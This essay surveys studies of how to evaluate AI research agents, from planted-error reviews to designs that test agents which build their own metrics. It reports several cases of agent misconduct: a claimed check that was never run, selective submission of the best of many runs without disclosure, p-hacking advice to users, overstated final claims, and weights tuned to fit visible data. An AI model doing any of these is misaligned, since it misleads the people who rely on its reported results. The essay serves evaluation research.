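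To count how many errors AI reviewers miss, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. This is relevant to evaluation because a check that nobody ran is also an omission.

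Litvak's study measures only whether systems notice problems when asked to look for them. The systems had no results of their own to defend and no opportunity to correct anything. The study also didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could have scored well.

An agent can claim to have run a check that it never ran. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report in which DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have tested its conclusion against a catalogue of 44 passages from two historical texts, but the code it had run contained no such catalogue. An AI judge that never compared the report with the code gave the report full marks. Evaluators who want to credit agents for checking their work therefore need evidence that the check took place. They could also rerun the analysis on altered data, as *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) does, to see whether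 the answer changes when it should.

### Searching for a significant result

A number can be computed correctly and still be misleading if it is the best of many attempts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) defines p-hacking as adjusting the choices in an analysis until a statistical test reaches significance. The usual threshold, p < 0.05, allows a false positive in 5% of tests where there is no real effect. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), a reviewer found that one AI system had run 159 tests at this threshold without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the effects were real, about eight tests would still appear significant.

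That system may have lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to apply it. Other agents have helped users who were deliberately searching for a significant result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. One user asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. Another already knew that removing a certain date would make the result significant, and asked the agent to find a valid reason for removing it. The paper doesn't give a rate, but the requests came from real users, not researchers trying to provoke the agent.

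Instructing agents to favour a hypothesis has had uneven effects in controlled experiments. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, but one agent's verdict flipped. Another agent more often counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures was significant, which raises the risk of a false positive. It did this in 5 of 20 runs, up from 1 of 20, though that difference could be due to chance. Because the researchers recorded the analyses as well as the conclusions, they could tell a changed estimate from a changed verdict. But the agents were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they would search for a favourable result on their own.

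*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that prior beliefs can bias agents' analyses. It also cites two earlier studies in which ordinary or slanted wording shifted agents' results only modestly, but explicit prompting could get them to inflate their estimates.

Users can select the results they prefer even when every agent is honest. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents running on four models analysed the same data and were free to choose how to clean it, which variables to include and which statistical method to use. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reports that such freedom produces substantial variation between runs. A user could run twenty analysts and publish only the most convenient report, and that agent's log would contain no record of the other nineteen.

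The clearest case of agents selecting results on their own comes from InnovationEval, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise it, agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task's rules. The agents were aware of what they were doing, which the evaluators could establish only from the transcripts.

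The A/B testing agent's team now also audits completed sessions. It looks for searches across metrics or time periods, data excluded after someone saw the results, and experiments that users extended after seeing interim results. Such an audit can catch a search that the final report leaves out, if the search took place in a session the team can read.

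## What happens when agents are given no metric at all?

Agents that must decide for themselves what counts as success can do much of the work, but experts have so far accepted almost none of the results. In 2026, METR's staff reportedly found none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers rejected agents' attempts at the same research, and none of 135 follow-up papers met the conditions scientists had set. Poor choices of data and measures explain part of this, but the trials also tested ideas, programming, writing and persistence, so they don't show how large that part is.

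The agents always had some guidance. They might know that the result should be a paper fit for a leading conference or should meet a scientist's list of conditions. They still had to work out from that description what data and experiments they needed, and decide when the work was good enough.

### Designing an evaluation

METR's evaluation-design task comes closest to testing the skill itself, because the model produces only an evaluation. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' proposals useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

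These descriptions conflict unless a proposal could meet the bar without being useful, for example by being sensible enough to discuss but not worth the weeks it would take to build. By either description, models improved over the year but still did not reliably design evaluations that METR wanted.

Agents do much better on tasks with checkable answers. METR rates the difficulty of such tasks by how long they take people, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

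It is less clear that models are improving faster on checkable tasks than on hard-to-verify ones. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no units, so it can't be compared with a tenfold increase in task length. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

There is good reason to expect some gap. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. According to Newsroom America, it has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

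METR drew a similar contrast in its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2. It saw a "substantial step" over Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The main evidence for the step was information from Anthropic and a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. In its summary for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) describes this task as a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training time and the model's prediction error determine the winner. METR's remark that Mythos 5 focused on poor metrics of success came from an open-ended research task, which had no such measures.

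OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite. But METR's original tasks are both easier and more verifiable, so the gap could come from either difference or both.

### Choosing evidence for an open question

An agent with a research question has to decide what evidence would answer it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested this with "shadow evaluations". The researchers give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

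The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw harness, had six days for each paper, with $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for GPUs, its own virtual machine and web access.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, understood the questions, and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. They then tested these promising hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and concluded that the hypotheses were false. The final papers presented these negative results as substantive findings, although the experiments were too small to support them.

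An agent that tests a new method on too few cases may abandon it even though it works. Suppose the method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. By a rough calculation, the agent has only about a 12% chance of getting a statistically significant result at the usual threshold if it tests the old method on 100 cases and the new one on another 100. It would need about 1,250 cases per method for an 80% chance.

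The authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments as unprincipled and said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. These are faults in deciding what to measure and on which data. The personas paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest mark on any criterion, so a lack of ideas was not its main problem.

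Even with sound evidence, the papers would have suffered from other faults. The authors found the writing dense and the results of limited interest. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They exceeded strict limits on paper length and spent less than half their credit for model calls, though they were encouraged to use the rest. They also finished with hours to spare, so lack of time doesn't explain why the experiments were so small.

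*Into the Unknown* gives agents more guidance on what counts as success. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and stated the conditions each follow-up would have to meet to succeed. Nobody has published answers to these follow-ups, so the benchmark checks submissions against the scientists' conditions instead of a known correct result. Claude Opus 5 drafted the detailed rubrics from the scientists' replies, and the scientists then made 112 edits across the rubrics and task instructions.

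A submission consists of a paper, its code and its logs. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, grades each submission four times against a list of specific questions and averages the results. The questions cover integrity (for example, whether reported numbers match the logs), completeness (whether the paper and code contain everything the scientist asked for) and sufficiency (whether the results meet the scientist's standard for success). A submission is valid only if it passes every question.

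None of the 135 submissions was valid. Most failed the integrity check, but the 21 that passed it failed on completeness or sufficiency, so unreliable reporting can't be the whole explanation.

The all-or-nothing rule may make the result look worse than it is. A paper with an independent 95% chance of passing each item on a 40-item rubric would pass all 40 only 13% of the time. A paper can fail this test and still contain useful research, though a scientist might reasonably refuse to overlook even one failed item if it concerns fabricated data.

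About half the 15 directions come without a single metric to optimise. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails, and must first decide which experiment would show this. Other directions, such as reconstructing functions faster than two existing methods do, are closer to an ordinary benchmark. Agents produced no valid submission on either kind, so the missing metric can't be the only reason they failed.

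The task instructions also gave the agents every condition in the rubrics in full, so the scientists had already decided part of what to measure. That left the agents to find experiments that would meet the conditions and to run them properly.

Agents have even more freedom when they choose the question themselves. For *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed five agent-written papers twice. They rated the papers fairly high on correctness, at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but lower on novelty and generality. Even a correct experiment provides little new evidence if its answer is predictable, and in 19 of the 20 reviews, the models judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design.

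### Judging results without a criterion

An agent needs some way to tell whether its result is good enough. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* examines this problem in the analysis of an experiment on flies. Scientists use light to alter the activity of a fly's neurons and then measure how its walking changes. The analysis has seven stages, from finding the flies in a video to testing whether the changes are statistically significant. A scientist may need days or months to build a single stage.

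The researchers gave these stages to general-purpose coding agents running models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each agent attempted each stage three times. To judge correctness, the researchers turned their standard, whether a scientist would use the agent's solution, into two numerical tests. Where they had correct labels, an agent passed if

score(agent) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(scientist),

where ε is a tolerance that they set with the scientists. If the scientist's software scored 90% and ε were 0.05, the agent would need 85.5%. Where no labels existed, the scientist's own result became the reference, and the agent passed if

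max |agentᵢ − scientistᵢ| ≤ ε,

meaning that none of its outputs could differ from the scientist's by more than the tolerance.

The second test can fail an agent that improves on the scientist's work. The researchers reduced this risk by revising their criteria to accept valid alternatives and by having several people check the reference solutions. These checkers found bugs in the scientists' code that peer review had missed.

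A lack of labels affects evaluators and agents differently. In one stage, the evaluators had labels, but the agents had neither labels nor a criterion. The table compares that stage with four others.

| Stage | What the agent could check its work against | How the evaluators judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking each fly's body | No labels or criterion | Labels | No passes |
| Locating 21 points on each fly | Training data and a defined criterion | Labels | Most agents passed reliably |
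| Recognising forward walking | Labelled training data | Labels | Nearly all attempts passed |
| Computing features of behaviour | Equations defining the features | Comparison with the scientist | Nearly all attempts passed |
| Dividing steps into phases | A few labelled examples | Comparison with the scientist | Only one agent ever passed |

Agents had to devise their own test of whether they were tracking the flies' bodies correctly, and every attempt failed. But the task also requires following several flies through a video without confusing them when one hides another, and the researchers attribute the failures to this visual difficulty. The last row is a further reason for caution about blaming the missing metric, because nearly every agent failed there despite having labelled examples.

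The agents' behavior provides better evidence than the pass rates. The researchers read through successive versions of the code and found that agents struggled most when they had no criterion and had to judge their current solution scientifically. Some agents sensibly made pictures of their intermediate results, as a scientist would, but they largely failed to interpret the pictures or act on them properly.

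When the instructions didn't define success, the agents' solutions tended to fall short of the standard that later stages needed. Once the researchers added a metric and a target, the agents could monitor their own performance on the data they had. The researchers made this change while improving their instructions, not as a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the agents were better at using a criterion than at inventing one.

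The agents in the shadow evaluations had the opposite problem. They had fairly good outside judgement but didn't use it properly. As instructed, they sent drafts to AI reviewers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, these reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. A more accurate metric would not have helped them much, because they already knew that the paper was not good enough. They needed to abandon the approach and design a better study.

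*Into the Unknown* also let agents decide when they had finished. Whenever an agent ended its session, the harness restarted it and asked it to assess its work, for up to five rounds or until the agent judged the submission complete. The agents had no time limit and spent about 14 hours per paper on average. None of the papers met the scientists' conditions.

### Other explanations for the failures

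A weak paper is poor evidence that the agent's metric was weak, because an open-ended project can fail for many other reasons. Suppose that success requires a good idea, a sound way to measure it, competent execution and a judge who recognises the result, and that each has an independent 70% chance. The project would then succeed 24% of the time. Perfect measurement would raise that only to 34%, so an agent could measure well and still fail most of the time.

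Long tasks are hard even when the criteria are clear. In the fly study, some agents attempted the whole analysis with full instructions for every stage, and they failed at stages they had usually passed separately. For three of those stages, the evaluators' test didn't depend on the agent's earlier results, so earlier mistakes can't explain those failures. Some failures in the six-day shadow evaluations, such as forgetting the page limit, look like the same problem.

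Vague instructions can make a competent agent look incompetent. In the fly study, loosely worded tasks produced solutions that differed from the scientist's for arguably valid reasons. When the researchers specified too much, the agent only had to implement someone else's method. This makes it hard to test whether agents can choose a metric, because such a test must leave something unspecified. The objection is weaker for *Into the Unknown*, where the agents knew all the conditions.

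Judges also differ in taste. The shadow-evaluation paper describes two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. The authors who graded the agents' work also knew that an AI had written it, and may have preferred their own approach. Still, confident reviewers gave scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, which are low enough that a different reviewer would be unlikely to accept the paper.

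Two AI judges, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, gave the five papers in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They disagreed most about one paper. Gemini scored it 6 and asked for minor revisions, while Muse scored it 4, with verdicts of rejection or major revision. Two reviews of the same paper by the same model differed by only about half a point on average, so most of the gap between the models reflects a consistent difference in strictness. The models agreed much more about what was wrong with the papers. A judge's list of faults may therefore be more reliable than its verdict on whether a paper passes.

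*Into the Unknown* had a more specific conflict of interest, since GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and a contestant, and it did best on integrity. Favouritism can't explain the main result, though, because all of GPT-6 Astra's papers fell short too. On METR's task, whether the staff would find an evaluation useful depends partly on what they already have and what they plan to study next, information a model might not have.

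Human researchers also choose bad criteria. The neuroscience study criticises an earlier benchmark for allowing an average error of 30 cells on a cell-counting task, when some images contained as few as nine. A program that reported no cells in such an image would be within the limit. None of these trials gave people the same open-ended task under the same conditions as the agents, so they can't establish that agents choose worse measures than people do.

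The samples are also small. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail both shadow evaluations a quarter of the time. The researchers repeated one of the evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result probably isn't specific to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw. The fly study covers a single analysis, and *Into the Unknown* has only 15 problems, however many agents attempt them.

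Newer models may do better. The fly study's models are well behind the current ones, and the shadow evaluations' models are no longer the strongest. The researchers behind the shadow evaluations plan to repeat them on more papers with newer models. In *Into the Unknown*, the newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored better on integrity but produced no valid papers. On METR's task, which is closer to the skill in question, Opus 5.5 was at least near the threshold.

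Comparisons that keep the task the same and remove only the metric are more informative about the missing skill than any of these final verdicts. Jaffe and Sherburn's version of TasteVal without the metric comes closest to a controlled test, and the models were roughly half as efficient on it. That result and the change that followed when the fly researchers added criteria to their instructions both suggest that agents do considerably worse when they have to supply a metric, but neither suggests that a metric would have been enough to make the rejected papers acceptable.

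## How could an evaluation test agents that supply their own metric?

An evaluator can let agents measure their own work however they like, then score the outcome with a better measurement that the agents cannot access. The reasoning behind this approach predates AI agents, and researchers have already run several such tests on them. In nearly all of these tests, though, the agent still knew what counted as success.

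### Two precedents

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied models trained on data from several sources and tested on data from a source they have never seen. For example, a model might be trained on scans from three hospitals and have to work at a fourth. Its developers train many versions with different settings, but have no labelled data from the fourth hospital for choosing among them. Some researchers did not report how they chose, so they might have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without its own rule for choosing a version.

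They compared three such rules on seven image datasets. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 67.0% when they held back some data from every training source, 63.8% when they left out one whole source at a time, and 68.9% under oracle selection. Changing the rule therefore shifted average accuracy by up to 5.1 points, while none of the eight specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than a point under the same rule.

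In one dataset of handwritten digits, colour is a misleading clue to the label. A method called IRM scored 70.2% there when researchers chose the version using test data (oracle selection), but only 51.8% when they used held-back training data. With two possible labels, 51.8% is close to guessing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that researchers label oracle results as such and limit access to the test source. For agents, this means scoring the candidate the agent submits and reporting the selection gap separately.

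Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much worse language models perform when the prompt, the wording that presents the task, is chosen without a large validation set. Earlier papers had reported that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but many had used large validation sets to choose the prompt. Perez and colleagues asked models to complete facts, such as where Dante was born, and chose among about a dozen prompts for each type of fact using only five labelled examples.

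The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For the largest model, GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, versus 9% for a random choice. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time.

Those models are old, and an agent today could collect more than five examples. But the experiment is still a good template, because it ran the same method with and without a good evaluation and measured the difference. It also included random choice as a baseline. Tests of agent-built metrics need this baseline too, because choices based on a sensible-looking metric can still be no better than chance.

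### Gauntlet

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write programs that play games. Their protocol, Gauntlet, gives an agent a description of a game, a raw interface for playing it and an empty file. The agent gets no example program and no stated budget or deadline. It decides how many practice games to run, which ones, and when its program is good enough. The finished program then plays without calling any AI model.

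The researchers saved every version of the program and later tested it on games the agent had never seen. For a roguelike, a game of exploring generated levels, this hidden test used 80 seeds, each of which produces one fixed game. They also used StarCraft II and a version of Civilization, and scored about 5,000 versions in all.

Winning is well defined, so these agents don't have to work out what to measure, but they do have to choose the data and decide whether to believe the result. During development, their measurements were too high about as often as too low, but their final claims were higher than the exam score in 18 of 21 cases. Agents almost never stopped after a failed test, so a result that was too high by chance was more likely to become the final claim than one that was too low.

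The agents also reused old evidence. In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that the agent ended itself, the last round of tests used only seeds the agent had already tried. The roguelike is deterministic, so an unchanged program always gets the same result on the same seed.

Huang and Xiao had every version, so they could remove much of the luck from the selection gap. When they used the same exam seeds to pick the best version and to score it, its median advantage over the submitted version was 0.05 on their scale. The advantage fell to 0.01 when they picked the version on half the seeds and scored it on the other half. Most agents had lost little by submitting the version they did, although in 36 of 100 sessions the better pick would have gained at least 0.02.

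The most informative experiment changed only the seeds on which an agent could test its program. Huang and Xiao paused a session and continued it as two copies, one with the seeds it had been using and the other with fresh seeds. Neither copy knew which it had. With Claude Fable 5, the copy with fresh seeds did better on the hidden exam in all nine completed pairs, by 12.4 points on average (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1). If fresh seeds made no difference, that copy would win all nine pairs about once in 512 tries. However, three of the twelve pairs the researchers started were never finished. If all three had gone the other way, a result at least that good would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

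Claude Opus 5 showed no clear effect in twelve pairs, but at least half of its programs already had perfect scores at the pause. Eight pairs with Claude Sonnet 5 were inconclusive, and some copies never used the seeds they were offered. Huang and Xiao conclude that fresh evidence helps when a program has room to improve and the agent uses the evidence. The harness supplied the fresh seeds, so the experiment measures the value of good validation data. It doesn't test whether an agent would realise it needed some.

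### Scientist World

In Scientist World, some agents design the evaluations used to test others. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes how agents turned 1,000 AI papers into research tasks without any human review. One agent reproduces a paper's method, a designer turns the result into a task, and others package and check it. The designer chooses the metrics, their weights and what the tested agents may not change. It also builds one evaluation that those agents can run freely and another that they never see.

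The designers follow written rules that also serve as a short guide to constructing a metric. They must score the quantity the paper tried to improve, not closeness to the paper's results, because nobody could beat the paper on closeness. If a paper claims to improve one thing without making another worse, they must measure both. They can't use running time, because it depends on the machine. A simple baseline must do clearly worse than the paper's method, or the task can't separate good solutions from bad ones. A program enforces some of these rules, for example by rejecting metrics with names like "deviation".

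In 37% of the tasks, a later agent found a problem serious enough to undo an earlier stage, so the first attempts were evidently often faulty. All 1,000 tasks passed a final check by an independent agent, but this is weak evidence of quality because only tasks that passed were released.

Lu and colleagues then had agents attempt ten of the tasks, starting either from the reproduced method or from scratch. Attempts that started from the method beat it 84% of the time, and those that started from scratch beat it 74% of the time. The rank correlation between visible and hidden evaluation scores was 0.57 for the first group and 0.69 for the second. Only 8% of attempts in the first group and 5% in the second improved on the paper in the visible evaluation but did worse than it in the hidden one.

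Agents seldom overfitted the visible evaluations, but that doesn't establish that the evaluations measured the right thing. The same designer built the visible and hidden evaluations, so if it misunderstood the paper's aim, both would contain the mistake and still agree. A stronger test would ask some of the papers' authors to design their own evaluations and check whether these ranked the attempts in the same order. The designers also started from papers that already reported metrics, and the later agents were given a ready-made evaluation, so neither group had to construct a metric for a new problem.

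### Five designs

The table lists five ways to test whether an agent can construct and judge a metric.

| Design | What the evaluator measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rank prepared solutions | Agreement between the agent's ranking and a costly hidden score | Run by Zhang and colleagues in EvalResearchBench |
| Optimise against the agent's metric | How much the target improves | Run by Ryan and colleagues |
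| Predict the hidden score | How accurate the agent's forecast and interval are | Proposal |
| Plant a flaw in a supplied metric | Whether the agent finds and reports the flaw | Run with flawed data and papers; apparently not with flawed scoring code |
| Remove the grader in steps | The hidden score with a full grader, with only a named metric, and with neither | Run in part by Jaffe and Sherburn |

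### Ranking prepared solutions

In this design, the evaluator prepares several solutions of different quality and gets a trustworthy score for each. For the hospital, doctors might judge five summarisers. Each agent under test then builds a metric and uses it to rank the five. The evaluator pays for the doctors' scores only once, because the same scores can be used for every agent.

Suppose the true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E. One agent's metric gives the order A, C, B, D, E and another's gives B, A, C, D, E. Kendall's correlation compares the two orders one pair at a time:

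τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Two metrics can have the same τ but lead an agent to submit solutions of different quality. Suppose solutions A to E have hidden scores of 80, 70, 68, 60 and 50. One metric reverses B and C, and another reverses A and B. Each orders the other nine of the ten pairs correctly, so both have τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If the agent submits its top-ranked solution, it will submit A with the first metric. With the second, it will submit B, which scores 10 points lower.

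The evaluator therefore has to report both the correlation and the loss from the final pick. The loss is not enough by itself. A metric that orders the solutions A, E, D, C, B picks the best one, but its correlation is −0.2, and it would pick the worst one if A were not on the list. A random ranking also puts A first one time in five, so the evaluator needs to average the loss over many sets of solutions before a low value is good evidence that the metric works.

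In EvalResearchBench, the prepared solutions are 13 AI models, and the hidden scores come from 14 established benchmarks of coding, professional work and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues gave each of nine agents three hours and $200 to build a cheaper test that would score and rank the models as the benchmarks do. The agents could see some reference scores, but eight benchmarks and nine models stayed hidden until the agents finished.

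Grok 4.7 built the best test, which put 74.9% of pairs of models in the same order as the benchmarks. That corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5. A test that gave every model the same score would get 50%. A baseline test of 120 questions, drawn at random from public sources that people had selected, got 68.3%, and only four of the eight agents with complete results beat it. The ninth agent's test used up its budget before it had scored all the models.

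Grok weakened its design by adjusting the weights of its questions until the models it could see came out in the right order. Six of its 20 questions on professional work carried 94% of the weight, and three leading models all scored 100% on that part. When Zhang and colleagues weighted all the questions equally, the scores matched the benchmarks better and the overall ordering barely changed.

Each agent made only one attempt, so small differences between agents mean little. Zhang and colleagues report how well each test matches the benchmarks' scores and ordering of models. They don't report how much worse the test's top-ranked model is than the benchmarks' best model, which someone using the test to choose a model would also need to know.

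In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had older models write exam questions in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. A model's skill at answering questions correlated at only 0.37 with its skill at designing them, so ordinary benchmark scores are a poor substitute for testing design skill directly. Models that wrote more faulty questions also tended to write questions that separated strong models from weak ones less well. However, the reference ranking in BenchBench can come from the pooled results of the generated tests themselves, and agreement with that ranking is weaker evidence than agreement with an outside score.

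### Optimising against the agent's metric

A metric can rank ordinary solutions well and still fail when a search exploits it. To test for this, the evaluator freezes the agent's metric, runs a standard search program against it and measures the target on the winner. Running the same search with a trusted metric provides a comparison:

share recovered = (T_agent − T_start) / (T_trusted − T_start),

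where each T is a score on the target. If the hospital's summariser starts at 50 on the doctors' scale, reaches 70 with the trusted metric and reaches 65 with the agent's, the agent's metric has recovered 75% of the possible improvement.

Ryan and colleagues ran this design with AutoMetrics, which builds metrics from about 80 human-rated examples. On Tau-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, optimising against the generated metric did at least as well as optimising against a reward that a program could verify. The evolved metrics in *Who Grades the Grader?* did about as well in a similar test. But Ryan and colleagues warn that experts still need to remove metrics that match human ratings only by chance. They also found that generating more data from a few sources can produce a metric that reflects quirks of the data.

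The evaluator should measure the target after searches of several lengths, because a metric with a rare fault may pass after a short search and fail after a long one. Every agent should use the same search program, because otherwise a strong agent with a poor metric might succeed because it has good instincts about summaries.

### Predicting the hidden score

Here the agent submits a forecast along with its solution, such as a score of 78 with a 90% interval from 74 to 82. Over many tasks, about nine in ten of these intervals should contain the hidden score. An agent could achieve that with absurdly wide intervals, so forecasters use a rule that penalises both width and misses. For a 90% interval, the penalty is

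width + 20 × the distance by which the score falls outside.

If the hidden score is 80, the interval from 74 to 82 has a penalty of 8, and one from 50 to 100 has a penalty of 50. An overconfident interval from 76 to 79 has a penalty of 23, which is 3 for its width plus 20 for missing by one point.

An agent could also forecast well by submitting a poor solution whose score is easy to predict, so the evaluator has to report the hidden score as well. An agent can't forecast a score when it doesn't know the scale, so on a task with no named metric, the evaluator could instead ask for the probability that doctors would prefer the agent's summariser to a given baseline.

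Nobody appears to have used this design. The closest evidence is the final claims that agents made in Gauntlet, which were optimistic and so suggest that the design would reveal a real weakness. But the agents volunteered those claims, and Huang and Xiao did not ask them how sure they were.

### Planting a flaw in a supplied metric

The evaluator could give the agent a faulty metric, such as scoring code that gives full marks to an empty summary, or a data split that puts the same patients in both the training and validation sets. It would then record whether the agent reports the fault, repairs it, exploits it or never notices. The evaluator also has to include sound metrics, so that false alarms count against the agent. Flagging 16 of 20 faulty metrics is a good result if the agent also flags 2 of 20 sound ones, but not if it flags 14.

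Researchers have already planted wrong labels in data and errors in papers, and agents missed many of them. A test could plant faults in metrics in the same way. This would be cheap because the evaluator would know where the faults are and wouldn't have to pay an expert to judge the results. The instructions should ask only for the best possible solution, because asking the agent to check the metric would suggest that it might be faulty. The main limitation is that an agent could spot a bad metric without being able to build a good one.

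### Removing the grader in steps

The last design runs the same agent on three versions of one task. In the first, a grader returns a validation score whenever the agent asks. In the second, the agent gets the name of the metric and labelled data, but no scores. In the third and hardest, it gets only a description of the aim. Suppose the agent's average hidden scores are 70, 62 and 45.

The score drops from 70 to 62 when the agent loses the grader but still knows the metric. The agent then has to hold back some data, write its own scoring code and work from noisier feedback. Mistakes in this work account for some of the 8 points, but even an agent that made none would lose some points, because it can't train on the data it holds back and the extra work takes time.

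The further drop of 17 points comes from not knowing the metric. Some of it may come from choosing a poor proxy or unsuitable data, and some from ambiguity. For example, an agent that aims for complete summaries when the hidden score rewards short ones would lose points for guessing differently from the evaluator, even if it measured completeness perfectly. A metric's name also hints at the solution, since an agent that knows the score counts unsupported statements can write more cautious summaries without measuring anything.

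The figures also don't mean that choosing a metric is twice as hard as using one, because a point may be harder to gain near the top of the scale than in the middle, and another task could reverse the two differences. The differences may also be partly due to chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 and the agent makes five attempts at each version, the standard error of each difference is 10 × √(2/5), or about 6.3 points. A difference of 8 could easily be noise, while 17 probably isn't. The evaluator would need about 25 attempts at each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.

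A fourth version would help to separate the agent's skill at building metrics from ambiguity in the description of the aim. The agent would work with a metric built by an expert who has seen only that description. If the agent scores 60 with the expert's metric and 45 with its own, the 15-point difference is a better estimate of what it loses by building its own metric, because the expert faced the same ambiguity.

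Jaffe and Sherburn tested the two extremes of this design, but they had no intermediate condition to separate the effect of losing the scores from the effect of losing the metric's definition. In Gauntlet, Huang and Xiao compared full access to the game with writing a program in one attempt or from a specification alone, and access added 10 to 78 points depending on the model. An agent with access can learn how the game works as well as test its program, so better measurement explains only part of that gain.

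### Who grades the grader?

Four of these designs need a hidden measurement of the target, and the other needs a fault that the evaluator planted. The agent has to build its own, worse metric mainly because it needs a score after every change, and the hidden measurement would take too much work to repeat that often. The evaluator needs only one score per submission. In the hospital example, doctors would need 1,000 hours to judge all 30 versions, but only about 33 to judge the final one. The evaluator should also fix its measurement in advance, as Chi and colleagues did by freezing their final evaluator before the first run.

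The objection does limit these tests, which cover only targets that somebody can eventually measure. An agent that does well on them might do worse on targets that nobody can measure. The alternative is to judge the metric itself. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI judge that reads two automatically built evaluations and decides which is more useful. The paper also reports how often the generated code runs and gives a meaningful result at the first attempt. These checks will catch broken evaluations, but a judge that only reads the code can easily approve a plausible metric that tracks the wrong thing. Someone then has to check the judge, ultimately against an outcome that people already trust, such as a won game or a doctor's verdict.

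Reading the agent's logs can't replace measuring that outcome. In one of Gauntlet's Civilization sessions, five newly built groups of settlers vanished. The agent blamed enemy attacks and built escorts, which didn't help. It then found that the cause was a lack of food, changed its program and confirmed in a replay that a new group survived. This was good research, but the finished program won only 2 of its 16 hidden games.

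### When several metrics are valid

An agent may build a sound metric that disagrees with the evaluator's. The established benchmarks in EvalResearchBench also disagree with each other. The same six models average 0.75% on ProgramBench and 87.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, so no single coding score can be close to both. The benchmarks also rank some models differently. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the best possible ranking in each domain would agree with only 91.2% of the benchmarks' pairwise comparisons of models. An agent that reaches 75% is therefore about 16 points below the best achievable result.

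The choice of reference can also change which agent ranks first. GPT-6 Astra's test best matched the scores of all 14 benchmarks, but Claude Fable 5.1's test best matched the scores of eight of them that were more compatible with each other.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by judging a metric by the choices it leads to, not by how closely it resembles a reference. If doctors like the summariser an agent chose, it doesn't matter that the agent used an unusual metric. This is a reason to optimise against the metric and measure the loss from the final pick rather than rely on correlation alone. The evaluator still has to describe the target clearly enough that a reasonable agent wouldn't aim for something else.

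### Memory and training

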